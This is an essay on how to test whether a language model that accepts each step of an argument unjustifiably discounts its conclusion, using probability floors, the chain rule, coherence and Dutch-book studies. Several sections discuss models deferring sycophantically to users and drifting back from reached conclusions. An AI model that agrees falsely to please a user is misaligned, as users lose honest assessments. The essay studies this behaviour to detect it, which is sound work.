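# When a language model accepts every step of an argument and discounts the conclusion, and how to test whether it does so systematically

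## What the behaviour is and what has to be shown

A person can present an argument to a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) one claim at a time. Sometimes the model accepts every claim but rejects the conclusion, giving the same reason in nearly the same words at each step. This may be good judgement, a mistake in reasoning, or a verbal habit that reflects no real doubt, and a single transcript is rarely enough to tell which.

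In an invented example, a user shows a model road-safety figures from a town that lowered the speed limit on its ring road. The user asks whether the model accepts that police recorded 41 injury crashes there in the two years before the change and 22 in the two years after. The model replies, "Yes, but this may not generalise." The user adds that traffic on the road stayed at the same level, and the model replies, "Correct, but this may not generalise." It also accepts, with the same caveat each time, that the town changed nothing else about the road and that similar roads nearby, which kept the old limit, had as many crashes as before. When the user then asks whether the lower limit probably prevented crashes on the ring road, the model declines to conclude that it did, because the findings may not generalise.

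The caveat about generalising doesn't apply, because the conclusion is about the same road in the same years. It would have been fair if the user had concluded that the next town would get the same result, though saying it once would have been enough.

A *walk* is a conversation like this one, in which someone puts the claims of an argument to a model one at a time and then asks about the conclusion. Each claim is a *step*. A *qualification* is wording that limits, casts doubt on or sets the scope of a claim the model has accepted or been asked to accept, such as "But this may not generalise". A qualification is *ungrounded* if nothing in the material the model received supports it. A note that the police had changed their definition of an injury halfway through would have given grounds for doubting the count, but the user's figures contain no such note.

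### Where the discount happens

A *discount* is a reduction in the weight a model gives to a step or to the conclusion, expressed in words or as a lower probability. It can happen at a step, when the model accepts a fact but gives it less weight. For example, the model may agree that crashes fell but say that two years on one road is little evidence. It can also happen at the conclusion, when the model gives every step full weight and still refuses to accept the result.

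In the ring-road case, the same words appear in the model's assessments of the steps and of the conclusion, which should make a reader suspicious. If the model has already given each of the four steps less weight because of a worry about generalising, and then rejects the conclusion because of the same worry, it has counted one doubt five times.

It is also unclear which part of the argument a phrase like "This may not generalise" casts doubt on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways of defeating an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in the way they usually would. "This may not generalise" looks like an attempt at undercutting, since it offers no evidence that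 the speed limit failed or that the police miscounted. So even when the model attaches the phrase to a step, the doubt is about the connection between that step and a later step or the conclusion, and a tester who records it as doubt about the crash figures has misread it.

### Valid arguments, probable arguments and the link

If the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion cannot be false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Argument and Argumentation*, 2021). Most arguments about matters of fact are weaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* gives an example: most Greeks eat olives, Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives. These premises make the conclusion likely, but it could still be false.

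The ring-road argument is of this weaker kind, so a model can fully accept all four steps and still have some doubt about the conclusion. The steps may also leave out relevant information. Towns tend to lower a speed limit after an unusually bad period, which tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the town does. A model that raised this would have a real objection specific to the ring road. New information like this can weaken a probable argument, but no added premise can make a valid argument invalid.

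People don't always agree on whether an argument is deductive or inductive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one popular account classifies an argument by the arguer's own intentions or beliefs. On that account, "Dom Pérignon is a champagne; so, it is made in France" is deductive for someone who thinks champagne comes only from the Champagne region, and inductive for someone who uses the word for any fizzy wine. A user and a model could easily classify the same argument differently without the user mentioning it or the transcript showing it.

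The remedy is to state the connection explicitly. A *linking claim* is the claim that if the steps are true, the conclusion follows or probably follows. In this example, the linking claim is that if these four things are true, the lower limit probably prevented crashes on the ring road. Once the model accepts that claim, "we can't be certain" is no longer a reason to reject the conclusion, which is only that the limit probably prevented crashes.

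Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why a walk through an argument needs a claim linking the premises to the conclusion, and why one such claim is enough. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid but refuses the claim that if they are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles admits that such a reader is under no logical necessity to accept the conclusion, so he asks the Tortoise to grant the link as well. The Tortoise does, then points out that he has not yet granted that the premises *and the link* together establish the conclusion. Achilles adds that claim too, but the same objection applies to every link he adds, so adding more never compels the Tortoise to accept the conclusion.

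A model that has never accepted the claim linking the premises to the conclusion can therefore reject the conclusion without contradicting itself, and a walk through the argument that omits this claim leaves that option open. Adding more linking claims after the first does not help, because agreeing to another statement is not the same as drawing the conclusion, which a reasoner has to do at some point.

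### Putting a number on acceptance

A "yes" is too coarse to measure any of this. Philosophers use the word credence for how strongly someone believes a claim, and Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* treats it as another name for degree of belief or degree of confidence. For testing a model, *credence* has the narrower meaning of the probability the model states for a claim when asked. The conclusion can then omit "probably", because the tester asks how likely it is that the lower limit prevented crashes and the model expresses its uncertainty as a number.

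We can also measure a model's credence without relying on its description of itself. Before it writes each word, a model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of every way of assenting, then doing the same for every way of dissenting. The credence is the total for assent divided by the sum of the two totals. If the model puts 0.60 on "yes" and its equivalents, 0.15 on "no" and its equivalents, and 0.25 on evasions, the credence is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. Evasions are left out because they don't show which way the model leans.

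They split phrases such as "I am quite sure that p" into an assent to p and a comment on the speaker's own confidence, and count only the assent. The same split works on "yes, but this may not generalise". A tester who records the "yes" and the qualification separately can see whether the qualification comes with a lower number or with no change at all.

Neither method directly measures what a model "really" believes. Hofweber and colleagues say that their measure captures revealed belief and would fail for a model that can lie. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, and prefer to examine its internal workings. A test for discounting only has to check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another, which it can do without establishing what beliefs, if any,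 lie behind them.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, the model produces a probability for each possible next token, a relatively probable one is added to the text, and the longer text goes back into the model. Chat services commonly choose the token partly at random. If, after "Yes, crashes fell", the model gives 60 per cent to a full stop and 40 per cent to a comma followed by "but", about four in ten conversations will contain a qualification at that step, although the model is the same in all of them.

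A *run* is one complete walk in a fresh session. One run that ends in a refusal shows little more than that refusal had some probability.

A model's earlier replies can affect its later ones, because its input includes the whole conversation so far and information passes from earlier tokens to later ones. The first "but this may not generalise" is therefore in the input when the model answers the second claim, and may well make the phrase more likely to appear again. If the same qualification appears four times in one conversation, the first could have arisen by chance and prompted the other three. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of previous prompts, but some chat products carry notes over from old sessions, and a tester has to switch that feature off.

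A real anecdote shows how hard it is to judge this behaviour without testing. In *Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation*, Hoffman describes leading ChatGPT through the mathematics of safe cooking temperatures. It eventually concluded that 145°F was safe with a threefold margin, but at each new turn it drifted back towards the official 160–165°F unless the user kept the analysis in view. This may be a stable tendency to side with institutions, or the official figure may allow for things the calculation left out, such as careless cooks and bad thermometers. The anecdote is suggestive, but it doesn't count how often the drift happens in fresh runs or compare the result with another subject.

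### Four things "I accept that" can mean

In the plainest sense, accepting a claim means believing it. The model is then giving its own assessment that crashes fell, and a low credence in the conclusion has to be consistent with its high credences in the steps. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, while there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no internal states to which this standard applies, and that a model with further training for truthfulness might.

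A model may instead grant a step for the sake of argument, so that the conversation can continue. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, describes a related attitude, in which practical pressures make it reasonable to accept something in one setting that one would not accept in another. He distinguishes this from belief, supposition and pretence. Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* argues that people must accept everything that follows from what they accept, but need not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. On this view, a model that grants the steps for the sake of argument must grant the conclusion in the same way, but it is not committed to any claim about the actual ring road. It can consistently say, "If all that is right, then yes, but I doubt the traffic figures."

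Deference can also look like a discount on the conclusion. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says "I like this poem" to a model that would otherwise judge the poem badly. If the model now calls the poem excellent, it has deferred. If it says that it can understand why the user likes the poem but sees important flaws, it has been courteous and kept its own judgement. In a walk, a deferential model accepts steps because the user put them forward, and its lower estimate appears only at the end, so the apparent discount comes from false agreement earlier on. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim, 2025) reports that models endorse a counterargument more readily when it arrives as a user's follow-up than when both answers appear side by side.

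A model may also qualify a conclusion out of politeness rather than doubt. The research on receptive conversation that Isley and colleagues draw on lists hedging as a sign of receptiveness.

Finally, "I accept that" can mean only that the claim appears in a document. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a system whose model answers questions about a scenario from a set of supplied documents. The prompt asks the model to quote its sources word for word, cite the file and decline questions outside the scenario, and it names a separate logic engine as the authority on which conclusions have support. Under instructions like these, the model is behaving as designed when it refuses a conclusion that neither the documents nor the engine supports. The user in the ring-road case pasted the figures in, so "correct" might mean only that 41 and 22 are the numbers on the page. A tester can avoid most of this confusion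 by asking the model whether it thinks the claim is true, is granting it for the sake of argument, or is reporting what the text contains.

### What a test must answer

Once the meaning of "accept" is clear and the link has been stated, a test has to show whether the discount is larger than the model's own doubts justify, whether it recurs, and whether it is specific to this kind of conclusion.

Some discount is reasonable, because small doubts about several steps and about the link add up. The *unexplained discount* is the amount by which the model's credence in the conclusion falls below the lowest value that probability theory allows, given its other credences. If it is zero, the credences are consistent, and anyone who still disagrees with the model should dispute a step or the link. If it is above zero, the model's stated probabilities are inconsistent.

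Recurrence means that the discount appears again in fresh runs, in other wordings of the same claims, and in other arguments for similar conclusions. Recurrence is necessary but doesn't prove a fault, because a discount based on a sound objection will recur too.

To test whether a discount is specific to a subject, we need a *control argument* with the same form, length and strength but a different subject. The control for an argument about speed limits could be about a farm that switched fertiliser, with yields before and after, unchanged rainfall, and neighbouring fields that kept the old product. If the model discounts the fertiliser conclusion just as heavily, the discount isn't specific to speed limits. A discount is a *systematic pattern* when it recurs across runs, wordings and arguments, occurs more often than in control arguments, and appears again in new arguments that weren't used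 to find it. How much repetition is enough is a statistical question.

The answers have to be read together. If the model keeps repeating "this may not generalise" while its credence in the conclusion stays high, the phrase is probably just a habit of wording. If its credence is low but fits its stated doubts about traffic data, the model has a consistent opinion about that data, and it may be right. An unexplained discount that also appears in the fertiliser argument suggests that the model has general trouble combining several claims to reach a conclusion. Only an unexplained discount that recurs for speed limits, and is smaller or absent for fertiliser, gives good reason to think that the subject of the conclusion causes the discount.

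## How much doubt the accepted steps allow

Once a model has put numbers on the steps of a valid argument, it has also limited the number it can consistently put on the conclusion. Call a claim's uncertainty one minus its credence, so that a step at 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.05. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of at least one false premise can't exceed the individual chances added together. So the conclusion can't be more uncertain than all the premises combined:

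P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(A1)) + (1 − P(A2)) + … + (1 − P(An))]

Here C is the conclusion and A1 to An are the premises. Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with recognising the importance of this limit, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Suppes had established it in 1966. Edgington illustrates it with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. If the length of each match is the probability of a premise, the overlap is the probability that both premises are true, so a conclusion that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.7.

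Suppose a model gives five premises 0.95 each. Their uncertainties add up to 0.25, so the lowest consistent credence in the conclusion (the floor) is 0.75. If the model gives the conclusion 0.40, the unexplained discount is 0.35. The floor drops quickly as steps are less certain or more numerous:

| Credence in each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
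| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With ten premises at 0.90, the floor is 0, so the model can give the conclusion any credence without contradicting itself. Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* gives the general rule. If every premise has uncertainty ε and the conclusion needs all of them, 1/ε premises are enough to lower the floor to 0.

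The floor is the worst case, in which no two premises are ever wrong together. If the doubts were independent, ten premises at 0.90 would all be true with probability 0.35. Adams and Levine don't assume independence, because it is a further claim about the world that doesn't follow from the credences. A tester shouldn't assume it either, since the floor is meant to follow from the model's own numbers. Those numbers don't commit the model to anything higher than the floor, because, by a theorem given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one, some coherent set of probabilities puts the conclusion exactly at the floor.

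Many arguments don't need every step. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion "Exactly 629 are Democrats" is unsafe because it depends on every answer, while "At least 600 are Democrats" can hold even if a good many answers are wrong. In a shorter argument, police counts and hospital admissions might each be enough to establish that injuries fell, so the conclusion loses its support only if both are wrong. A refined version of the limit gives each of these steps half weight. If each has a probability of 0.90, together they lower the floor by 0.10 instead of 0.20. A step that the conclusion doesn't use has no weight. A tester who counts such steps in full sets the floor too low and may miss a real discount.

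### Arguments that are only probable

None of this applies to an argument whose premises could all be true while its conclusion is false. In Edgington's first example, someone who is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. In her second, the three are playing tennis against one another, and the same two credences allow any degree of confidence that Mary will beat Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

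The ring-road argument is more like the tennis example, because its four accepted facts about crashes and traffic set no minimum probability for the claim that the lower speed limit prevented crashes. If the linking claim means "either one of these steps is false or the conclusion is true", adding it as a fifth premise makes the argument valid, and its uncertainty is added to that of the other four.

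A tester can do better by asking for the link as a conditional credence, meaning the credence the model gives to the conclusion on the supposition that all the steps are true. The same kind of question works for the steps, each on the supposition that the earlier ones are true. The chain rule of probability then gives a sharper limit:

P(C) ≥ P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × … × P(An given all earlier steps) × P(C given all steps)

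The product on the right is the probability that the steps and the conclusion are all true. The conclusion alone is at least that probable, because it is true whenever all of them are.

Suppose a model gives each of the four ring-road steps a probability of 0.95 when asked about it alone. It gives each later step 0.97 if the earlier ones are true, and the conclusion 0.85 if all four are true. Adding up the uncertainties gives a floor of 0.65 for the conclusion, while the chain rule gives a higher floor of 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.85, or about 0.74. A credence of 0.68 in the conclusion would therefore be too low by the chain rule, even though it is above the first floor.

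The gain is larger when the steps tend to be true or false together. Ten steps at 0.90 had a floor of 0, which made the argument seem untestable. If the model gives the first step 0.90 and each later one 0.99 given those before it, the probability that all ten are true is 0.82. If the argument is valid, that is also the floor for its conclusion.

Even this floor is pessimistic, because it assumes the conclusion is false whenever a step is false. The lower speed limit might have prevented crashes even if the traffic count was wrong. In the ring-road example, there is a 0.13 chance that at least one step is false. If the model gives the conclusion a 0.5 chance in those cases, its overall probability for the conclusion should be about 0.80, not 0.74. So a model with no unexplained discount may still give the conclusion a lower probability than its other answers imply. To check this, a tester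 also has to ask the model how likely the conclusion is if some step is false.

### One doubt charged five times

The ring-road model's repeated caveat gets expensive if the model lowers its credence each time.

Suppose all five steps of a valid argument come from the same police records, and the only reason to doubt them is that the records may be unreliable. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the records being reliable, it should assign at least 0.8 to the conclusion, because reliable records would make all five steps true. A model that instead applies the factor of 0.8 at every step gets 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

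Under the chain rule, the model should have used its credence in each step given the earlier ones, but it used its credence in each step taken alone. The first step should get 0.8. In this simplified case, supposing that the first step is true largely removes the worry about the records, so the second step should get close to 1 given the first, and each later step should get close to 1 given the steps before it.

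The additive limit can't catch this mistake. Five steps at 0.8 have a total uncertainty of 1, which puts the floor at 0, so 0.33 is allowed. It would even be the right answer if the steps had five unrelated doubts of the same size. Conditional questions usually separate the two cases, but a model that also answers 0.8 to each of those is still coherent at 0.33. In that case, the model's stated reasons can reveal the mistake. If it cites the same police records every time, it is treating what it describes as one doubt as if it were five.

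Automated checking can make the same mistake. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) scores each step of a model's reasoning by randomly keeping or dropping earlier claims, according to how likely each is to be sound, and then checking how well the remaining claims support the step. This stops one bad step from making later ones look good. But the method decides independently whether to keep each starting claim, so it would keep all five claims from one police database only 33% of the time, even if an error in one meant an error in all of them.

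People who forecast by multiplying probabilities have argued about a similar problem for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, named it the "multiple stage fallacy". He argues that a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. People estimate each stage's probability on its own, when they should assume that every earlier stage has succeeded. Even those who know this don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their estimates less than seeing one. They also forget that there may be another route to the same result, and they tend to give middling probabilities to stages that deserve very high ones. If ten stages each deserve 0.99, their joint probability is about 0.90, but giving each stage 0.90 lowers it to about 0.35. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that the result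 looks convincing because each middling estimate seems reasonable. Listing many alternative ways for an event to happen can similarly make it look too likely.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was a blogger's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. The blogger, jefftk (2016), replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote explained. He had left out alternative routes because he thought them negligible, with physical revival of the frozen body below 0.1%. He admitted that an early version had so many "other" categories that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. But he still thought the method was good, because it makes people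 think through the steps and businesses use it successfully to predict how many website visitors will become customers.

Both sides accept the multiplication, which is just the chain rule of probability, and disagree only about whether people can estimate the probabilities well. I would give the business example less weight than jefftk does, because a company can measure how many visitors get past each stage, but nobody can make a similar measurement for a single argument about a ring road.

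The tester chooses the steps, and that choice can affect the result. Splitting the same argument into ten claims instead of five adds no new doubt, but it gives the model five more chances to lower its confidence. The wording of the question can make this worse. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) used a prompt that invited models to "err on the side of caution and output moderate probabilities" when unsure. A tester who included that instruction when walking a model through an argument would be asking for the middling numbers that Yudkowsky warns about.

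### When refusing the conclusion is sound

A model can be right to reject a conclusion even when it accepts every step, most clearly when the argument is long. In the preface paradox, an author believes each statement in her book but is also sure that the book contains a mistake. Edgington explains that combining two near-certain beliefs lowers confidence very little, but combining hundreds can reduce it to almost nothing. If the book makes 300 independent claims and the author gives each a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%.

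A model that accepts each of thirty steps but rejects the conclusion may be consistent, because small doubts about the steps can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. It should say so and, ideally, identify which steps contribute most. This explanation doesn't work for a short argument whose steps the model is confident in. If a valid argument has five steps and the model gives each a credence of 0.95, its credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.75, even if it has general doubts about its own reasoning.

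Another sound response is to reason backwards. If the conclusion is less credible than the premises, a false conclusion is evidence that some premise is false. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics this way. He was more certain that he was holding a pencil than of any premise in an argument that he couldn't know it.

Coherence permits Moore's move of doubting a premise because the conclusion seems false. Hofweber and colleagues note that coherence requires someone with conflicting beliefs to change at least one, but doesn't necessarily determine which. They also describe a strong belief as one that is harder to give up when it conflicts with weaker ones, which suggests revising the claim with the least support. For a model to keep a valid conclusion at 0.40, the uncertainties of its five premises must add up to at least 0.60. At 0.95 each, they add up to only 0.25. The model could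 lower one premise from 0.95 to 0.60, or all five to 0.88. If it leaves every premise at 0.95, it has refused the conclusion without making Moore's move.

The order of a walk matters because the conclusion usually comes last. A model may give a step a credence of 0.95 before seeing the conclusion, then reasonably revise that credence afterwards. A tester should therefore ask for the steps' credences again after the conclusion and calculate the unexplained discount from the later set, so that a reasonable revision isn't mistaken for a contradiction.

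Moore's move also requires a reason to doubt the conclusion that is independent of the argument. For the ring road, that could be evidence from other towns that lower limits rarely make a difference. Without such a reason, the model may just be showing belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

The link between the steps and the conclusion can also be weak. Suppose a model gives the four ring-road steps a 0.80 chance of all being true, but gives the conclusion only a 0.50 chance if they are, because towns tend to lower limits after an unusually bad period. The floor is then 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, and a model that states 0.40 has no unexplained discount. It can keep its view of the crash figures and should state them without hedging, while making clear that its doubt is about what they prove. If it had earlier accepted the link at 0.85, it should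 lower that number.

When none of these explanations fits, the model should raise its credence in the conclusion. Someone who has no objection to any step or to the link, and no separate evidence against the conclusion, has no reason left to doubt it.

### How inconsistent models already are

An unexplained discount is one kind of incoherence, and models' probabilities are incoherent on many subjects where nobody suspects a special reluctance to accept the conclusion. A discount is evidence of such reluctance only if it can be distinguished from the incoherence on those subjects.

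Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured this background across 15 models, using 365,100 answers. They relied on a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in which each stated probability is the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. The probabilities are coherent exactly when no combination of these bets guarantees a profit. A combination that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

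In the five-step example, a bettor sells the model a bet on each premise at 0.95 and buys a bet on the conclusion at 0.40, which leaves the bettor with 4.35. If all five premises are true, the bettor pays out 5 and collects 1 on the conclusion, for a profit of 0.35. If one premise is false and so is the conclusion, the bettor pays out 4 and again keeps 0.35. Every other outcome is at least as good for the bettor, so the guaranteed profit is 0.35, which equals the unexplained discount.

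Andrews and Sarkar define the arbitrage profit as the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They used a fresh session for every question. One model gave 0.4000 for the range just below zero and 0.3833 for the range just above it, which add up to 0.7833, but it gave 0.8167 for the two ranges together. That inconsistency guaranteed a profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

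Averaged over 100 combinations of stock and day, the arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. The highest profit was nearly 100 times the lowest, although the models' accuracy scores differed by only about a tenth. Rounding could account for a profit of no more than 0.00005.

On the same scale, an unexplained discount of 0.35 in a five-step argument is spread over six bets and scores 0.058, far above the average for GPT-OSS-120B. But the largest discount a five-step argument can produce, with every premise at 1 and the conclusion at 0, scores only 0.167, which is less than Mistral Small's ordinary incoherence about share prices. The comparison is rough, because the measure depends on which questions are asked and can only rise as questions are added. Still, whether a given discount is unusual could depend on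 the model.

Some of the other results are directly relevant to walks, but they all come from GPT-OSS-120B and share prices, so they may not apply elsewhere.

- Incoherence rose when Andrews and Sarkar asked about combinations of events, such as two stocks moving together, and not just about each event alone. The steps and conclusion of an argument are connected in a similar way.
- Asking all 14 questions at once nearly removed the incoherence. A model that can see its earlier numbers in a conversation may therefore make the last one fit.
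- The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so the incoherence was mostly not random noise, and averaging repeated answers helped only a little.
- Irrelevant remarks made it worse, in some cases by a factor of ten. The largest effects came from a user who had a "gut" feeling of around 70% and one who felt "really optimistic". Even a remark about having had coffee that morning had a significant effect.

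The last result matters to anyone who tests a model by arguing with it, because an enthusiastic user makes this sort of remark, and some of the resulting discount may have nothing to do with the argument's subject. The control argument therefore has to be presented with the same enthusiasm.

Older models did badly on simpler checks. Freedman and Toni asked models for the probabilities of a claim and its negation, which should add up to 1. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the total differed from 1 by more than 0.10 in 59 of 100 pairs. In about a third of cases, GPT-4o also failed to rate a more specific version of a claim as less likely than the original.

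Lowering the floor by a fixed tolerance can allow for the background. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a version of Adams's limit that lets each inference fall short by a small amount, with the amounts adding up along a chain. If control arguments usually fall short by 0.05, for example, then 0.30 of a 0.35 discount still needs explaining. Coherence does not show that a model's answers are correct, because a model that is sure of everything can be consistent and wrong. In the same preprint's experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters became almost perfectly coherent after training, partly by becoming almost certain of most of its answers.

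### Whether the numbers are beliefs

The test only checks whether a model's answers are consistent, so it remains valid even if the probabilities the model types don't express beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar likewise treat coherence as a property of responses. Anyone who relies on inconsistent answers has received inconsistent advice, whether or not the model believes them.

The objection does limit what a tester can infer. An unexplained discount shows that the model's probabilities conflict, but not which of them is wrong. If a model gives 0.95 to every step it accepts, without having that much confidence in the steps, it raises the floor for the conclusion, and its 0.40 for the conclusion may be a more careful estimate than any it gave for the steps.

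The kind of model being tested also matters. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs, and they argue that it has no obligation to be coherent, since the text it imitates isn't. They argue that a model further trained for truthfulness does have this obligation. On this view, an unexplained discount is a failure of rationality in a chat model with such training, but not in a model trained only to predict text.

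Researchers can also try to estimate a model's confidence from its internal activity instead of its typed answer. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers to estimate how strongly each of 12 models treats statements about cities, medicines and word meanings as true. The estimates were seldom exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed to make them so was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. This is some evidence that models' internal states can be fairly consistent about simple facts. It doesn't show that they stay consistent through a five-step argument, and the estimates depend on how the researchers trained the classifiers. But if such a method put the conclusion at 0.80 in a model that typed 0.40, the fault would more likely be in how the model reports its confidence than in how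 it combined the steps.

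## What happened when models were led through arguments

Researchers have often argued with language models, usually to find out whether the models give in. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, came closest to running a walk with controls. The study used 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion and a total of 132 one-sentence arguments, with three to seven arguments for the same answer to each question. GPT-5 suggested the first list of topics and arguments, and Cisneros-Velarde checked by hand that every argument was relevant and contained no false information.

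One question was whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Eastern and Western churches, was a good religious event. The arguments were that it let distinct Christian traditions develop, preserved the original Creed in the Orthodox churches, and restrained the popes' claims to power over the East.

In the dialogue version of the test, the model receives what looks like the record of an earlier conversation. In it, a user states each argument and asks "Do you agree?", and the model appears to reply "I agree" each time. Cisneros-Velarde wrote these replies in advance. The model must then answer the contested question with either "I agree" or "I disagree."

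Other versions used YES and NO, listed the arguments in a single paragraph without replies, or stated the conclusion and asked the model to confirm it. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the majority answer counted. Cisneros-Velarde turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so the 50 answers were probably nearly identical and are little evidence of how separate runs would differ.

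The table shows how five open-weight models responded in the dialogue version when they had to answer the question directly with "I agree" or "I disagree". The numbers are out of 30 questions. Where agreements and disagreements don't add up to 30, the other answers took neither side. "Switched" arguments belong to a different question.

| Model | Agreed before any argument | Agreed after the arguments | Disagreed after the arguments | Agreed after switched arguments, same subject area | Agreed after switched arguments, other subject area |
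|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 17 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 13 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 9 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 5 |

Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, disagreed with 29 of the 30 conclusions before it saw any arguments. It still disagreed with 17 (about 57%) when the transcript showed it agreeing to every argument. So it is easy to produce a transcript in which a model agrees to every argument and then disagrees with the conclusion.

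The wording of the answer made a large difference. gpt-oss-120b went from 1 agreement to 17 when agreeing meant saying "I agree", but only from 4 to 5 when it meant saying "YES". In the YES/NO version its NOs fell from 9 to 2, so the arguments mostly moved it from "no" to no clear answer. Both versions had the scripted word for agreement in the record after every argument, so simple copying can't explain the gap. Cisneros-Velarde argues that "I agree" invites a personal answer, which suits a dialogue in which the model has apparently been giving its own opinions.

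In the paragraph version, gpt-oss-120b gave 18 YES answers but agreed only 12 times, which seems to support this. But in the printed example, the YES/NO paragraph states the conclusion just before asking about it, and the agree/disagree paragraph doesn't. If the other prompts were built the same way, that extra sentence may account for some of the YES answers.

### What the switched arguments rule out

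Cisneros-Velarde tested whether the models moved simply because the record made them look agreeable. The test paired each question with arguments that belonged to another, so a model might have a record of agreeing to several claims about a revolution before being asked about the Great Schism. For gpt-oss-120b and both Llama models, almost all of the movement disappeared, which is good evidence that they had been responding to the content of the arguments.

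Cisneros-Velarde concludes that, in general, agreement depends mostly on the content of the arguments rather than on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user whatever the merits). The figures for the two smallest models fit this conclusion less well. When the switched arguments came from the same subject area, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B agreed exactly as often as they had with the proper ones. For both models, the figures for every answer category match the originals in both the dialogue and paragraph versions, which is odd enough to suggest a copying error. With arguments from another subject area, Gemma still agreed with 5 conclusions, up from none.

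This check compares relevant arguments with irrelevant ones rather than with equally strong control arguments, so it can't show whether a model is unusually reluctant to accept conclusions about some subjects. The models changed their answers most often on political questions and least often on religious ones, but the religious arguments may have been weaker. The number of arguments had no clear effect, although seven separate reasons ought to support a conclusion better than three.

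### Why 57% isn't a rate of unexplained discounts

Llama 3.3 70B's acceptances were scripted, so they aren't evidence of what the model accepts. Nobody knows which of the arguments it would have accepted if it had answered for itself. It might have answered that the Schism did little to restrain the popes, in which case its rejection of the conclusion conflicts only with words that someone else attributed to it. The scripted agreement could also make another "I agree" more likely.

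The arguments also support their conclusions without entailing them. A historian could accept all three claims about the Great Schism and still think that it did more harm than good, because of the conflicts that followed. Cisneros-Velarde chose arguments for one side only, so a model with information about the other side has a legitimate reason to doubt the conclusion. The record contains no linking claim and the models gave no credences, so we can't calculate a floor for the conclusion and measure an unexplained discount from it. The models were also restricted to two answers, so they couldn't add a qualification such as "but this may not generalise".

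None of this counts against the study's own finding, which is that one-sided arguments can change a model's answer.

### Reaching a conclusion and then losing it

In the informal conversations Hoffman describes, the models' agreement was unscripted. In the one about cooking temperatures, ChatGPT used US government data on how long poultry must stay at a given temperature to work out that 145°F was safe, then drifted back towards the official 160–165°F.

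In the poultry conversation, the model reached the conclusion and stated it rather than refusing it, but its later replies didn't start from that result. A commenter on Hoffman's site distinguishes a thought someone can't reason *to* from one they can't continue to reason *from*. A walk that ends as soon as the model answers the final question would record that conversation as a success.

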